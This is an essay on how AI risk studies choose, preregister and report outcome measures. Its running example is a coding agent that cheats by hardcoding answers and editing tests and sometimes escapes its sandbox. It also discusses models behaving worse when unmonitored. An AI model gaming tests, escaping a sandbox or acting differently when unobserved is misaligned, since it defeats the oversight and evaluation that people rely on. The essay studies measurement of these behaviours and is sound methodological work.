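1. Several measures of risk are defensible for the question asked.
2. They point in different directions on the same data.
3. The researchers were free to choose among them after seeing the results.

If the argument is right, the reported direction is weak evidence about whether risk is rising. The argument doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith, but each of its premises could be false.

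#### Are several measures defensible?

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might answer no. If an AI system could escape human control and do irreparable damage, they might argue, the only measure that matters is the probability of that happening. A fall in petty cheating would not reassure them, and they would see the coding team's other rows as distractions.

This is a good objection to answering a question about catastrophe with an average rate. But nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so researchers who care only about catastrophe need a proxy. They might count sandbox escapes in tests, attempts to disable monitoring, or the model's successes at tasks it would need for an escape. These proxies can conflict, just as the rate and the share do. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview described less misbehaviour but more ability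 to do harm, and both affect the chance of a disaster. The objection therefore rules out some measures but usually leaves more than one that is defensible.

Other measures drop off the list on inspection. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models behave worse when told that nobody is monitoring them. It took the attack success rate, in per cent, in each condition and computed

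$$\text{Gap}=\text{ASR}_{\text{unmonitored}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{monitored}}.$$

The safety score is 1 if the gap is zero or negative, and otherwise 1 − Gap/100. A model that attackers defeat 90% of the time both with and without monitoring scores 1, while a model that they never defeat with monitoring and defeat 5% of the time without it scores 0.95. The gap is a sensible measure of whether a model behaves differently when unmonitored, which was the subject of the experiment, but the score would rank these two models in the wrong order if it were used to measure safety in general.

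#### Do they disagree on the same data?

Much apparent disagreement comes from different data. Larger models can be harder to trick in one study and easier in another because the researchers used different attacks, model families or training methods. In Canale's collection, the largest pre-trained models were the least truthful, but larger models were more accurate on a truthfulness test when the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. This difference came from the prompt, not from the choice of outcome measure.

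Two measures can move in opposite directions because they are shares of the same total. Canale cites a preprint on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that read images. As model size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, "language shortcuts" fell from 27.5% to 4.7% while "visual sycophancy" rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100% at each size, so they are probably such shares. If so, one could not have fallen without the other rising, and neither trend shows whether the larger model failed more often.

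The coding experiment and the Pythia classifiers do satisfy this premise. In both, the researcher can compute the opposing outcomes from the same runs.

#### Was the choice free to follow the result?

A prior theory can determine which metric to use before there are any results. The 2023 blog post on coherence gave Hägele and colleagues some protection against the charge that they chose their metric for its results. If a theory really determines the outcome measure, the researchers had no choice to make, and the argument that they selected among measures fails.

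Few theories are that specific. A theory that capable systems become less coherent doesn't determine whether to report the amount of inconsistency or its share of the error. Canale's framework is more exact than most, but it leaves the choice of budget open. It compares the growth of safety costs with the growth of a budget, and α = 1 is the dividing line only if the budget grows in proportion to the number of parameters, $N$. If developers increase the training data in step with the parameters, as is common, training computation grows roughly as $N^2$, and measured against that budget the dividing line is α = 2. A cost that grew as $N^{1.2}$ would then be a growing share of a budget proportional to $N$ but a shrinking share of training computation.

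The argument needs only that the researchers had this freedom, whether or not they used it.

#### Does the conclusion follow?

The strength of the evidence from a selected result depends on how many measures were available and how accurate they are. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we think risk is equally likely to be rising or falling, and that each measure independently points in the right direction 70% of the time. A team that wants to show a rise reports a rising measure whenever there is one.

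| Measures available | Reports a rise if risk is rising | Reports a rise if risk is falling | Probability of rising risk, given such a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 97% | 51% |

With ten measures to choose from, the team would report a rise in nearly any case, so its report of one is almost no evidence that risk is rising. A report of a fall from the same team would be strong evidence that risk is falling. With three measures, the team reports a fall only if all three fall, which happens 34% of the time if risk is falling and 3% of the time if it is rising. A reader who sees that report could be about 93% confident that risk is falling. A trend claim that goes against what the researchers hoped or expected to find therefore deserves more weight than one that matches it.

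The calculation assumes that risk is moving in one true direction, which the measures track imperfectly. If the outcomes describe different things, as the rate and the share do, there may be no single true direction. A reported rise is then accurate for the outcome measured and misleading only if it is taken as a rise in risk generally.

Disagreement between measures can be informative, but only if readers can see it. Canale treats different measures of what is given up for safety as complementary, each with its own blind spot, and treats their disagreements as information. The Pythia results support this view, since rising computation and falling example counts together show why robustness takes more computation, which neither figure does alone. This is a good reason not to distrust a paper that reports both numbers just because they disagree, and it somewhat strengthens the case against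 a paper that reports only one.

### Which outcomes are interchangeable

Whether a choice of outcome was suspicious, harmless or correct depends on how the alternatives relate to one another. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, offer a way to sort them. They wrote for psychologists who run every reasonable analysis of a dataset, and their concern was that researchers call analyses equally reasonable without checking. They describe three ways in which two alternatives can fail to be equivalent:

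- **Measurement.** One captures the construct better than the other.
- **Effect.** They answer different questions.
- **Power or precision.** One gives a much less certain estimate, for example because it uses far fewer cases.

A researcher can then classify each choice. Its alternatives are equivalent if there is good reason to expect practically the same answer from all of them, which makes the choice among them arbitrary. They are non-equivalent if evidence or theory shows that one is better justified for the question, or if they address different questions. They are uncertain if the researcher has no good reason to consider them equivalent or non-equivalent, or suspects a difference but can't say which alternative is better.

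They simulated a study of whether inflammation leads to depression, with 300 people and a true direct effect of 0.20 in standardised units. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for extreme values into 1,216 analyses. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, so without the sorting, anyone who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

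The sign depended strongly on whether the analysis controlled for fatigue. In the simulated world, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared consequence distorts the relation between its causes. Del Giudice and Gangestad then discarded the analyses they could rule out on principle. Because the role of fatigue would be uncertain in a real study, they kept the analyses with and without it separate, which left six of each. The six estimates that did not control for fatigue were all significant and between 0.14 and 0.16, while the six that did were between −0.04 and 0.01 and not significant. The full set had looked unreliable because it mixed two stable answers that rested on different assumptions about causes.

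Measures of AI risk can be sorted the same way, but in a trend study, a measure that is as valid as others on average can still mislead if its validity changes along the trend. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of a weak agent's cheats but only 45% of a strong agent's. If the true cheating rate rises from 5% to 8%, the measured rate falls from 4.5% to 3.6%. Canale warns about this bias and suggests planting known failures at each model size to measure what fraction the detector catches.

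Applied to the outcomes in the coding experiment, the sorting looks like this:

| Choice | What could separate the two | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Two judge models that catch the same fraction of planted cheats at every stage of training | Only chance | Equivalent |
| Judge's count or edit detector | The edit detector misses more as the agent's methods get subtler | Non-equivalent, and the judge is better |
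| Rate per attempt or share of passing programs | The pass rate | Non-equivalent, because they answer different questions |
| Rate or expected harm, with constant severity and use | A constant factor | Equivalent for the direction of the trend |
| Rate or expected harm, with known changes in severity or use | The size of those changes | Non-equivalent, and expected harm is better for total damage |
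| Rate or expected harm, with severity mostly guesswork | An unknown factor | Uncertain |

The rate and the share move together when the pass rate is constant, but they diverge when the pass rate rises faster than cheating does. The pass rate is almost certain to change in a study of training or capability, so researchers can know in advance that the two measures may diverge. The choice between them is no longer arbitrary once researchers say whether they mean the operator's risk or the customer's. A team that says only "risk" has not fully specified its question, and averaging the two trends would not fix that.

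Expected harm is harder to classify because it includes severity, which makes it more relevant than the violation rate but less precise. Suppose the rate of violations halves while use stays the same, and the team believes that the average violation now does between one and five times as much damage as before. Expected harm is then between 0.5 and 2.5 times its earlier level, so the team can't tell whether it rose or fell. For such uncertain choices, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend examining the alternatives separately and presenting the work as exploratory. A team could report the fall in the rate and add that total harm also fell unless the average violation became at least twice as damaging.

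The classes also affect how to interpret disagreements between measures. If two equivalent measures show opposite trends, at least one of the results is probably noise, or the measures were not equivalent. If a good measure and a bad one disagree, the bad one can be ignored. If measures of different things disagree, both trends may be real, and a paper that presents either one as the overall trend in risk gives an incomplete account.

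Researchers could abuse the sorting too, by declaring an inconvenient measure non-equivalent and dropping it. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers have to justify each classification with evidence or theory. In their own example, they doubted one of four blood markers because it barely correlated with the other three, without looking at its relation to depression, the outcome they were studying. The coding team could likewise plant cheats, test the edit detector on them, and discard the detector if it missed most of them. Discarding it because the team didn't like its trend would be ordinary selection.

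## Preregistering the outcome

Researchers who have already seen which way every measure moves can usually find a good reason to prefer one of them. Preregistration requires them to choose before they see the results, in a dated public record of the study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses. In Gelman and Loken's terms, this fixes the analysis choices φ in advance, so the data can't influence them.

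Preregistration works well against researchers picking a measure that changed only by chance. It helps less when the measures have real trends in different directions, because a researcher may know from earlier experiments which measure rises and which falls, and register the one that suits their claim.

### How registration works

Before collecting data, researchers write down what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. They deposit this plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the plan private for a while. In the paper, they report the registered analysis whatever the result, list their departures from the plan, and label everything else as exploratory. If the coding team had registered the cheating rate as its outcome measure, it could still have reported the sandbox escape, but as an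 unexpected finding that calls for a new study.

In a registered report, researchers also submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they collect data, so reviewers can object to the outcome variable while it is still easy to change. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the results however they turn out. An editorial in *Neurobiology of Language* argues that this removes the incentive to extract weak positive findings from null results. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces a prototype to the mid-1970s, when Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

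### A registration for the coding agent

Suppose the coding team wants to know whether the rise in its agent's cheating holds for newly trained agents. It could register this plan:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Does longer training raise the operator's risk, meaning the chance that an attempt is a cheat? |
| Models | Ten new training runs of one open model, identical except for the random seed |
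| Range of optimisation | Versions saved at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 training steps |
| Tasks | 1,000 tasks that the team has not used before, one attempt per version |
| Primary outcome | Cheats per valid attempt |
| Cheating | A named judge model, with a fixed version and prompt, flags hardcoded answers and edited tests. Failed cheats count. Honest partial solutions don't. |
| Refusals | Valid attempts without cheating |
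| Invalid runs | One rerun after a crash, then exclusion. If more than 5% of attempts at any stage are invalid, the result is inconclusive. |
| Check on the judge | 500 planted cheats per stage. If the share caught differs by more than ten points between stages, the result is inconclusive. |
| Secondary outcomes | Cheats as a share of passing programs, destroyed user data, sandbox escapes and refusals, all reported, none able to replace the primary outcome |
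| Pilot work | One agent at three stages. Cheats per attempt rose from 5% to 8%, and their share of passing programs fell from 25% to 10%. The team chose its primary outcome after seeing both. |

For training run *k* after *s* steps, let *A* be the number of attempts, *V* the number of invalid ones and *C* the number of cheats. The primary outcome is

$$R_k(s)=\frac{C_k(s)}{A_k(s)-V_k(s)}.$$

The team fits a straight line to $R_k$ against $\log_2 s$ for each run, so the slope $b_k$ is the change in the cheating rate each time training doubles. With $\bar b$ for the average of the ten slopes and $s_b$ for their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

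$$\bar b\pm 2.26\,\frac{s_b}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

Risk counts as rising only if the whole interval lies above 0.25 percentage points per doubling, which amounts to one extra cheat per 100 attempts over the full range. It counts as falling if the whole interval lies below −0.25, and as flat if the whole interval lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Any other result is inconclusive. If the average slope were 0.6 points and the standard deviation 0.4, the interval would run from 0.31 to 0.89, and the team would report a rise. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it would run from 0.03 to 1.17, and the team would report an inconclusive result under the rule it agreed in advance, even though the slope is significantly above zero.

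The entry on pilot work matters most to a sceptical reader because the team chose the rate already knowing that the rate rose and the share fell. A positive result would show that the rise in the rate wasn't an accident of one training run, but not that the rate was the right thing to measure, so the team also states in the plan whose risk is at issue.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. That fell to 2 (8%) of the 25 later trials, all of which had been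 registered before publication.

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials could have reported success, not far below the earlier 57%.

Registration began for all the trials at once, so the comparison can't separate its effect from other changes around 2000. The institute became more involved in designing trials, and ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall.

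The outcomes also changed. Judging by the primary outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This shift doesn't explain the fall in successes, even though lowering blood pressure is usually easier than preventing a death, because successes also dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The later trials' 8% success rate is also unusually low for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

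*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports from the same period. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to believe unless psychologists almost never test a wrong idea or seldom submit their failures to journals. But the gap can't be credited solely to fixing the outcome in advance, because registered reports also guarantee publication, and researchers may choose them for hypotheses they doubt.

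*Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons, which group registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies and find smaller gaps. In one, 64% of the preregistered results were positive, compared with 79% of the others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The guarantee of publication may therefore account for much of the difference Scheel and colleagues found.

### When it pays to bind the analyst

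In *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2022) start from the point that a researcher who wants only the truth has no need to commit to an analysis plan in advance. They then ask when a reader should demand one from a researcher with other interests.

In their model, an analyst sees *n* results, each either a success (1) or a failure (0). Each is a success with the same unknown probability θ. The analyst reports some of them to a decision-maker, who accepts or rejects a claim. If $a=1$ means acceptance, $|I|$ is the number of results reported and *c* is the cost of reporting one, the two sides get

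$$u_{\text{analyst}}=a-c\,|I|,\qquad u_{\text{decision-maker}}=a(\theta-\underline\theta).$$

The analyst always wants acceptance, but the decision-maker wants it only if θ is above the threshold $\underline\theta$. Because reporting is costly, the analyst will never report more than $1/c$ results, so the decision-maker can't simply demand to see everything.

Suppose $c=0.2$, so the analyst reports at most five results, and the decision-maker accepts the claim if she sees at least four successes. If the analyst can pick from 50 results, he will almost certainly find four successes even when θ is only 0.3, so she learns almost nothing from his report. If he instead names five results in advance and she ignores the other 45, he reaches four successes 3% of the time when θ is 0.3 and 53% of the time when θ is 0.7.

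Kasy and Spiess conclude that plans help when the analyst has many choices and full reporting is hard. When the choices are few and full reporting is easy, the decision-maker may do better without a plan. They also show why the analyst should usually write the plan, since he may know which measures are informative.

Their basic model assumes that all the results measure the same underlying quantity, as when a team has several detectors for the same cheats. It doesn't fit the choice between the cheating rate and the share of passing programs, because an analyst who names one in advance can still mislead a reader who wanted the other.

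### Proposals for AI research

Machine-learning researchers already hold back a test set, which they use only once a model is finished. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, pointed out that this doesn't stop researchers from choosing an outcome that makes their model look good. They cite an earlier study of how often people re-post messages on social media. A model that predicted whether a message would get at least ten re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time, mostly because few messages get that many. When the model predicted the number of re-posts from the same data, it explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

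Hofman and colleagues proposed that researchers register twice. Before training, researchers commit to the question, the outcome, the metrics and the rival models, and they register again before opening the test set. Machine-learning researchers tried the procedure on a sample problem during interviews, and several might have overstated their model's performance without it.

Vaccaro extends preregistration to behavioural experiments on AI agents. To show how much freedom researchers have, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6.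 The models' results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushes estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report consistent human-like anchoring, and present this selected result as a robustness check.

Vaccaro's simulation concerns the choice of runs far more than the choice of outcome, since every specification used the same index. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences between models. She calls the simulation an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

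Her template for registrations does cover outcomes. Researchers name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the result that would decide the question. If a language model does the scoring, they give its version and prompt, and explain what happens when it refuses. They also record:

- the exact models, settings and full text of the prompts;
- how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those results shaped the hypothesis;
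- every variation they will use as a robustness check, with a promise to report them all;
- rules for changing the design midway, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%;
- a statement that data collection has not begun.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, addresses evaluations of AI systems more generally. An evaluator sets goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers it before going on. The evaluator may return to an earlier stage, but must document and justify the change. The protocol is meant especially for small and medium-sized teams, but the paper criticizes large developers more sharply, complaining that recent system cards explain little about why the company chose the tests it reports or whether it ran others. Registration would answer these questions for the comparisons in Anthropic's cards, where the group of earlier models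 changed from one card to the next.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration assumes that researchers make their plan before the results exist. But with a released language model, anyone can get the results in an afternoon. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes that researchers finish their method on current models, register it along with a list of eligible future models, and run the decisive test on the first of these to come out.

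The list has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan also states how many unusable answers disqualify a model and which model then takes its place.

The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect, or hack, if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

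| Task | Hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both, in the registered test | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Thomas and colleagues followed their own protocol for the registered test, committing to their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Only one of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model worked on Grok 4.20. But the new model produced four other false effects, under combinations that had not produced them in its predecessor. Waiting for a newer model would therefore not have prevented false effects if a researcher could still search for combinations that produced them.

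Many of the 44 food-diary "hacks" were probably chance, since a coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in 31% of cases. Only two reached 59%, the rate needed for significance at the 5% level with 100 pairs. By the published rates, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and prompt counted as hacks, and a combination that had fooled one model fooled the next 27% of the time. Success on one model was therefore almost no guide to success on the next, and a fresh batch of diaries might have exposed most of these hacks just as well.

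The peer reviews are better evidence that a new model is needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-written when it received them ten at a time, while the next models to give usable answers labelled none as AI-written. Sonnet's result is probably a quirk of that model, which a repeat with the same model would reproduce.

Someone who registered on a random day of the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for an eligible model. Each new model adds just one point to a risk trend, but a team could fit its trend to existing models, register a forecast for the next one and see whether the forecast holds. At the pace of releases in the study, five new models would come out in about two and a half months, though they might differ little in capability.

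The protocol also can't stop selection among real trends. Thomas and colleagues planted real effects in the food diaries and found that a test on the next model detected them about as often as a second test on the same model did. A good safeguard should preserve real effects in this way, but the coding agent's two opposed trends would probably carry over to the next model just as well, so a team could preregister either one and expect it to hold.

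### Registered studies of AI so far

Some researchers who study language model behaviour now register their work, but registered studies of risk trends are hard to find. The examples below therefore concern other questions.

*IatroBench* (2026) tests whether language models leave out medical information that people need. It was registered on OSF and includes a table of deviations from the plan, some of them large. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. It also called for excluding empty answers, but those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were instead given a harm score of 4. Under the registered rule, five of the six models showed significant harm and GPT-5.2 did not (p = .08). Readers can judge the change because the plan is public.

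*Alignment Backfire* (2026) contains one exploratory study and three registered ones on safety instructions in groups of AI agents, and compares languages rather than levels of capability. In *Before the Choice* (2026), the registered criterion required a probe of a model's internal activity to beat four baselines. The probe clearly beat only one, and the paper reports the failure and leaves out the follow-up tests that depended on success. For a study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers fixed the prompts, scoring and denominators in a plan, where they also recorded what they already knew.

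*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) comes closest in form to a registered trend study, although it examines how small language models learn words. It set out hypotheses for nine training conditions and required each prediction to hold in all nine.

A study can also be called "preregistered" without using an independent registry. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the word means that the researchers saved predictions in dated files in their own project, with a digital fingerprint of each. They disclose this, but outsiders still have to trust their records.

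### Objections

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Researchers can run it secretly, see what works and then register that. Vaccaro replies that researchers should have to commit in advance precisely because it is so easy to try many experiments, and that her template asks for the history of pilot tests. People can lie about that history, but a written record makes lying riskier. Publishing the code is no substitute, because others can repeat the final experiment but can't see the ones the researchers abandoned.

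A team that secretly pilots 20 independent measures when nothing has changed will probably find at least one significant trend. If it then registers that measure and collects new data, the chance of another significant trend in the same direction is only 2.5%. Registration therefore guards against chance findings from a secret pilot, provided the new data are independent of the pilot. Repeating the same tasks on a model that answers the same way every time would only reproduce the pilot's results. Registration does much less when the pilot finds a real trend or a quirk of the models tested, because the new data will probably show it too.

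A team that has read a model's published scores can't make a blind prediction about them, even if it hides nothing. It can use new tasks, train new models or wait for the next release. Otherwise, it should call the study exploratory.

A researcher could also register ten plans privately and reveal only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Neither safeguard would catch someone who spreads different plans across several registries.

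Registration achieves little if researchers ignore their plans. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) reviews evidence that this is common. In one comparison, about half of preregistered psychology studies failed to report all their planned hypotheses. Another comparison, of 300 papers, found frequent undisclosed deviations and plans that lacked detail. Researchers also switch outcomes in registered clinical trials. Registration still makes these changes detectable, but only if someone compares the plan with the paper.

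Some deviations from a preregistered plan improve a study. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) preregistered standard tests that assume roughly normal data, but the models often gave answers at the top or bottom of the scale. The paper used other tests instead, explained why, and reported that the direction of every effect stayed the same.

Maziarz's objection is more fundamental. He argues that even if everyone followed a perfect plan, journals would still reward novelty and results would still depend on small design choices, so researchers would register whichever design they expected to give a publishable result. He calls this "pre-hacking". The field would still fill up with contradictory results, even if each study were honest on its own.

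One team studying AI risk could register the cheating rate as its outcome and another the share of passing programs, and both could follow their plans exactly and publish opposite conclusions. Registration would show that neither team changed its outcome afterwards and would give readers a list of the planned studies, but it would not establish which outcome matters. Maziarz suggests, among other things, analysing the data in many defensible ways, though that method has its own problems.

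A registered plan can also commit researchers to a bad measure. If the coding team had registered its edit detector, it would have had to report a misleading fall in cheating. Testing the detector on planted cheats, in a pilot or during the main study, could reveal the flaw. If the problem appears later, the team should report the registered result, explain why it no longer trusts that result and present the better measure as unregistered. Critics also fear that fixed plans will make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated registered reports well above standard papers for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

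### Agreeing on the outcome with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the idea as an alternative to exchanges of critical papers. Adversarial collaboration partly meets Maziarz's objection, because the two camps have to register a single plan.

Suppose one researcher thinks longer training makes coding agents riskier and another thinks it makes them safer. They first agree on whose risk they mean, then choose a primary outcome and a detector. Each writes down a prediction and the result that would change their mind. A third party scores the runs without knowing which version of the agent produced them. The two researchers publish the result together, with separate comments if they still disagree about what it means.

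Such an agreement would have helped in the dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI*, where both sides decided how to count the experiments after seeing the results. If they had agreed beforehand to count only the hardest MMLU questions, and to count each model family once, the result would have been two to one for rising incoherence. That would have settled the count, though they could still have argued about what it implied for superintelligence.

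Opponents may refuse to work together, or settle on a measure that neither side cares about because it threatens neither. They can also share a blind spot, such as trusting a judge model that misses subtle cheats. Sometimes they predict the same results. If both expect the cheating rate to rise and the share of passing programs to fall, no experiment on those two outcomes can settle their argument, because they disagree about whether the operator's risk or the customer's matters more.

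## Reporting every outcome that was measured

Full reporting means that researchers give the result for every outcome they measured, whichever way it moved. If some people care about the operator's risk and others about the customer's, the coding team can publish both the cheating rate and the share of passing programs. Unlike preregistration, full reporting offers some protection against selection among real trends, because the paper still includes the inconvenient trend.

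Medicine is the best place to check whether researchers follow such a rule, because a clinical trial has a protocol, a plan written before the first patient joins. Outsiders can compare the outcomes planned in the protocol with the published ones.

### Planned and published outcomes in medicine

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched the applications made in 1994 and 1995 to the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They found protocols for 274 randomised trials, 102 of which had led to a journal article by 2003. They listed the outcomes in each protocol and its amendments, then looked for them in every article from that trial. The protocols and articles contained 3,736 outcomes, with a median of 27 per trial.

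Of the 99 trials that measured whether a treatment worked, 70 omitted at least one of those outcomes from their published results. Of the 72 trials that measured harm, 43 omitted at least one harm outcome. Many other outcomes appeared with too little detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. The median trial omitted or incompletely reported half of its benefit outcomes and 65% of its harm outcomes.

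Researchers were more likely to fully report statistically significant outcomes than nonsignificant ones. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant outcomes when the outcome measured benefit, and 4.7 times as high when it measured harm. If researchers fully report half of their nonsignificant outcomes, these ratios imply that they fully report about 71% of the significant benefit outcomes and 82% of the significant harm outcomes. The estimate for harm is rough because it comes from 18 trials and its 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 12. Both ratios also exclude most of the outcomes that were left out entirely, because only 11 researchers told Chan and colleagues whether their unreported outcomes had been significant.

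Of the 82 trials with a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy in primary outcomes between the two. In 26 trials, a planned primary outcome became a lesser outcome in the article, and in 20, one was missing from the article. In 12, a lesser outcome became primary, and in 11, the article included a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies.

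Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the documents for all 42 trials showed otherwise. For 23 trials, researchers later explained why they had omitted benefit outcomes. The most common reasons were lack of statistical significance, lack of clinical importance and lack of space in the journal, each given for seven trials.

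By 2015, registration was routine and many journals had endorsed the CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) guidelines. CONSORT requires a trial report to define all planned primary and secondary outcomes and to explain any changes to them made after the trial began. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading medical journals listed as CONSORT endorsers enforced these requirements. They checked all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks.

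For each trial, they used a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, the last registry entry from before that date. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for each of them, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague checked it again. Each trial took one to seven hours to assess. An outcome that had changed still counted as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

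| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |
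| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 58 | 23 |

The figures for *Annals* and the *BMJ* come from very few trials. The *New England Journal* did best on primary outcomes but reported fewer than half of the planned secondary ones. Across all five journals, the articles also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

### How journals and authors replied

Goldacre and colleagues sent a letter about each of the 58 trials with an undisclosed discrepancy. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and both said that articles lack the space for all planned outcomes. This is hard to accept, because the same articles included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also suggested that readers could compare the documents themselves.

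*Annals* editors argued, more convincingly, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows any change that authors disclose and explain. But *Annals* articles had disclosed only 6% of their new outcomes as new.

In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors. They judged that nearly every reply contained an inaccurate or problematic statement. They were assessing responses to their own criticism, but they published the full correspondence, so readers can check their judgements.

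Two of the authors' objections have some force. One team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and Goldacre and colleagues counted each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undisclosed additions. The team thought this exaggerated the problem. It does inflate the count, but a team that can choose between the results at three months and 24 months can still report the more favourable one. Another team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, when nobody analysing the data yet knew which patients had received which treatment. A choice made then can't easily favour the treatment, though CONSORT still requires authors to disclose it. Few AI evaluators could use the same defence, because they usually know which model produced which score.

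The project did not determine how often the changes made a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that found eight studies of that question, in which outcome switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

The CONSORT-Outcomes extension, published in 2022, addresses such problems with 17 more specific items. It asks authors to define each outcome by what they measured, how they expressed it for each participant, how they combined results across participants, and which time point they used. It also asks them to identify unplanned outcomes, describe any correction for multiple tests, and give the results for all planned outcomes or say where to find them. If the coding team followed these rules, it would have to specify whether "cheating" meant cheats per attempt or cheats per passing program.

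### Primary outcomes, corrections and indices

When a team reports twelve outcomes, noise in any one of them can mislead readers. Researchers usually guard against this by naming one primary outcome, testing it alone, and treating the secondary outcomes as supporting evidence. This works less well when they name several primary outcomes. In the Danish study, 24 of the 63 trials whose articles specified a primary outcome had more than one.

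Researchers who want to draw firm conclusions from several outcomes can use Holm's correction. They sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and count that outcome and all later ones as not significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, even if the outcomes are correlated.

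Here is the correction applied to four invented p-values:

| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| B | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| C | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| D | 0.200 | Not reached | No |

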